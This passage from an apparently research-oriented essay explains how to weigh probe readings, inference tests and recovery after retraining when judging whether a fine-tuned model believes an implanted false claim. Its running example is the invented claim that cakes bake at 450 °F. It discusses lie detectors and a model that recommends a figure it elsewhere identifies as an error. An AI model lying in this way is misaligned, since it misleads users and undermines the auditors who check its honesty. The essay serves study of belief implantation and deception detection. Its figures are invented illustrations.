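- The model quickly returns to 350 °F after retraining on unrelated facts. This is twice as likely under suppression. The ratio is only 2 because a model that has changed its mind may still remember the old figure.

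Multiplying the three gives odds of 4 × 1/3 × 2 = 8/3 for suppression, which is a probability of (8/3)/(1 + 8/3), or about 0.73.

The multiplication assumes that the results are independent among suppressed models and among revised ones. They probably aren't, because some revised models will remember 350 °F much better than others, and a strong memory could both sway the probe and speed up recovery. A quick recovery is therefore less surprising once we know the probe reading. If its likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, the odds of suppression are 1.6, which is a probability of 0.62.

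Suppose the researchers use the same method to implant true facts, and the probe classes 40% of them as false. The models have no apparent reason to disbelieve these facts, so the probe is probably reacting to something about implanted claims in general. If so, it would favour 350 °F in about 40% of revised models instead of 20%, which would lower its ratio from 4 to 2.

| Assumptions | Probe | Inferences | Recovery | Odds | Probability of suppression |
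|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results independent | 4 | 1/3 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| Recovery partly repeats the probe | 4 | 1/3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Probe also errs on implanted true facts | 2 | 1/3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The results for the cake model are the same in every row, but information about the tests moves the conclusion from suppression to a slight preference for revision.

#### Adding in-between belief

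In all three rows, we assume that the model has either suppressed its belief or revised it. To include in-between belief, we need the probability of the whole pattern of results under each hypothesis. Suppose it is 0.08 under suppression, 0.05 under revision and 0.20 under in-between belief. The first two figures keep the ratio of 1.6 from the second row. With equal priors, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is its figure divided by the sum of all three, 0.33. This gives 0.24 for suppression, 0.15 for revision and 0.61 for in-between belief.

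The apparently strong support for in-between belief depends heavily on the 0.20. Three tests with two outcomes each can produce eight patterns, so if in-between belief is equally compatible with all of them, each has a probability of only 0.125. To justify 0.20, supporters of in-between belief would have to say, before seeing the results, that they expect patterns like this one more than others. The prior matters too, and someone who thinks in-between beliefs are rare would start well below one third.

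| Assumptions | Suppression | Revision | In-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors; likelihoods 0.08, 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| In-between belief allows all eight patterns equally | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Prior of 10% for in-between belief, 45% for each of the others | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Equal priors; probe corrected for its errors on implanted true facts | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

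In the last row, the probe favours 350 °F in twice as many revised models, so the likelihood under revision doubles to 0.10. The other likelihoods are unchanged. No hypothesis has a probability much above 60% in any row, so the results don't support reporting that such a model "really" believes either 350 °F or 450 °F.

### Discounting and grouping real results

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios like these for an implanted claim, so precise calculations on real models would be mostly guesswork. The example still helps identify which results deserve less weight.

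#### Measures that training targeted

If fine-tuning rewards a certain result, that result becomes likely whether or not the model believes the claim. A model trained to answer 450 °F might do so 99% of the time whether it has suppressed its old belief or revised it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the answer isn't evidence for either. Results from Sutradhar and Roger's final model should also be discounted heavily wherever a test resembles the judge of belief that rewarded the model during reinforcement learning.

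The discount applies only to results that training made more likely. If a model trained to answer 450 °F still answers 350 °F, that is strong evidence, because training made that answer unlikely.

Choosing among models or prompts can have a similar effect to training. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 system prompts for a claim and kept the one that did best on Context Comparison, which shows a model the true and false accounts side by side. That prompt's score on the test will be somewhat inflated, since part of its lead may be luck. Picking the best of 20 favors high scores much less strongly than thousands of training steps do, so the score should be discounted less. Researchers can avoid this inflation by setting some tests aside until they have finished choosing.

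Training can also affect a measure unintentionally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on five false claims, including the one about cakes. The training biased the models' activations towards the subject of the implanted claim, and the bias shrank when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text. Researchers using an internal measure might mistake this trace of recent training for a difference in belief.

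#### Measures that share a source of error

Results that could all be wrong for the same reason should count roughly once. Suppose the cake model fails four versions of the "find the error" test, and each failure has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of suppression. If the failures are independent, the ratios multiply to 16. But if the model tends to name whichever claim looks least conventional, the four failures may be worth little more than one, and the combined ratio should stay near 2.

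To find out how much a further result adds, researchers would have to run both tests on many models with known beliefs and check, separately for suppressed and revised beliefs, whether errors on one test go with errors on the other. Until someone does this, it is sensible to group results by what could make them misleading, such as familiarity with the claim or a mistake by the model that grades the responses. A memory of the old claim might also affect both a probe and a recovery test, whether researchers score recovery by accuracy or by savings. One result in each group then gets substantial weight, and the others get little.

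#### Checks on implanted true facts

A measure deserves more weight if it gives the right result for true facts implanted in the same way as the false claim. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes passed a check of this kind, though the surprising tone of some documents may still have influenced the results.

Behavioural tests need this check as much as probes do. Suppose a model abandons the claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F when told that it was recently fine-tuned on something false. If it also abandons 70% of the true facts implanted alongside that claim, the result mainly shows that it doubts whatever it learned recently. If it keeps nearly all of the true facts, something else must be leading it to reject the cake claim, and lingering disbelief becomes a better explanation. The model could also be rejecting the claim because it sounds implausible, so the true facts should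 include some that sound just as odd.

### What the verdict is for

The right weights also depend on why someone is asking.

A company that plans to run the cake model's oven code wants to predict which temperature the model will write. The best evidence is a large sample of code the model wrote under realistic conditions. If that sample is good enough, the company hardly needs to settle what the model believes. Probe readings are useful mainly for situations the company can't sample. Cooney and colleagues describe a similarly modest use for lie detectors. Their "weak hope" is that a detector can help auditors even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not specifically to lying.

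Judging honesty is more demanding, because it depends on whether the model believed its statement was false when it made it. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know this in the context where it lies, whereas some earlier studies count a contrary belief in any context. For example, a model might recommend 450 °F in a recipe but identify that figure as an error in someone else's text. The critique is enough to make the recipe a lie under the looser definition, but not under the stricter one. The useful evidence for the stricter definition is the model's reasoning and activations while it writes the recipe. A recovery test helps little here, because it examines the model after further training.

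Their "strong hope" is that detectors could support statements such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal" with 95% confidence. Reaching 95% from even odds requires a combined likelihood ratio of 19. The cake results give at most 8/3, so other independent evidence would have to supply a factor of about 7.

Someone who fine-tuned the model to remove dangerous knowledge needs to know whether the information remains, not whether the model believes it, because a remembered recipe for a toxin is as dangerous as a believed one. Comparing the hypotheses that the information remains and that it is gone changes how much weight recovery deserves. In the cake example, a quick return to 350 °F had a ratio of only 2, since either memory or belief could explain it. If the same return occurs in 90% of models that retain the information and 5% of those that don't, its ratio for retention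 is 18. Inferences based on 450 °F counted against suppression, but they are almost no evidence about retention, because a model can reason from a new claim and still remember the old one.

### A reporting template

Cooney and colleagues sketch a structure for arguing that a model lacks a certain belief. It separates the claim, the measured evidence, and the assumptions needed to infer the claim from the evidence. A report on an implanted claim can separate the same three parts and be much shorter. The entries below continue the invented cake example.

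| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and purpose | Does the model believe that cakes bake at 450 °F? We want to know whether its recipes are honest. |
| Training | Synthetic documents about baking, including recipes. We did not use any of the tests below as a reward or to choose between models. |
| Results | The probe favours 350 °F while the model writes recipes. Its inferences follow 450 °F. It returns quickly to 350 °F after retraining on unrelated facts. A full profile by task, with unclear responses, is attached. |
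| Known cases | The probe classes 40% of implanted true facts as false. We have not checked the inference test on them. |
| Shared errors | A memory of 350 °F could explain both the probe reading and the recovery, so we count recovery at 1.2 instead of 2. |
| Verdict | Suppression 0.21, revision 0.26, in-between belief 0.53, with equal priors. In-between belief falls to about 0.20 if its prior is 10%. |
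| What would change it | Reasoning in which the model mentions 350 °F before writing 450 °F would favour suppression. Consistent use of 450 °F across many new tasks would favour revision. |
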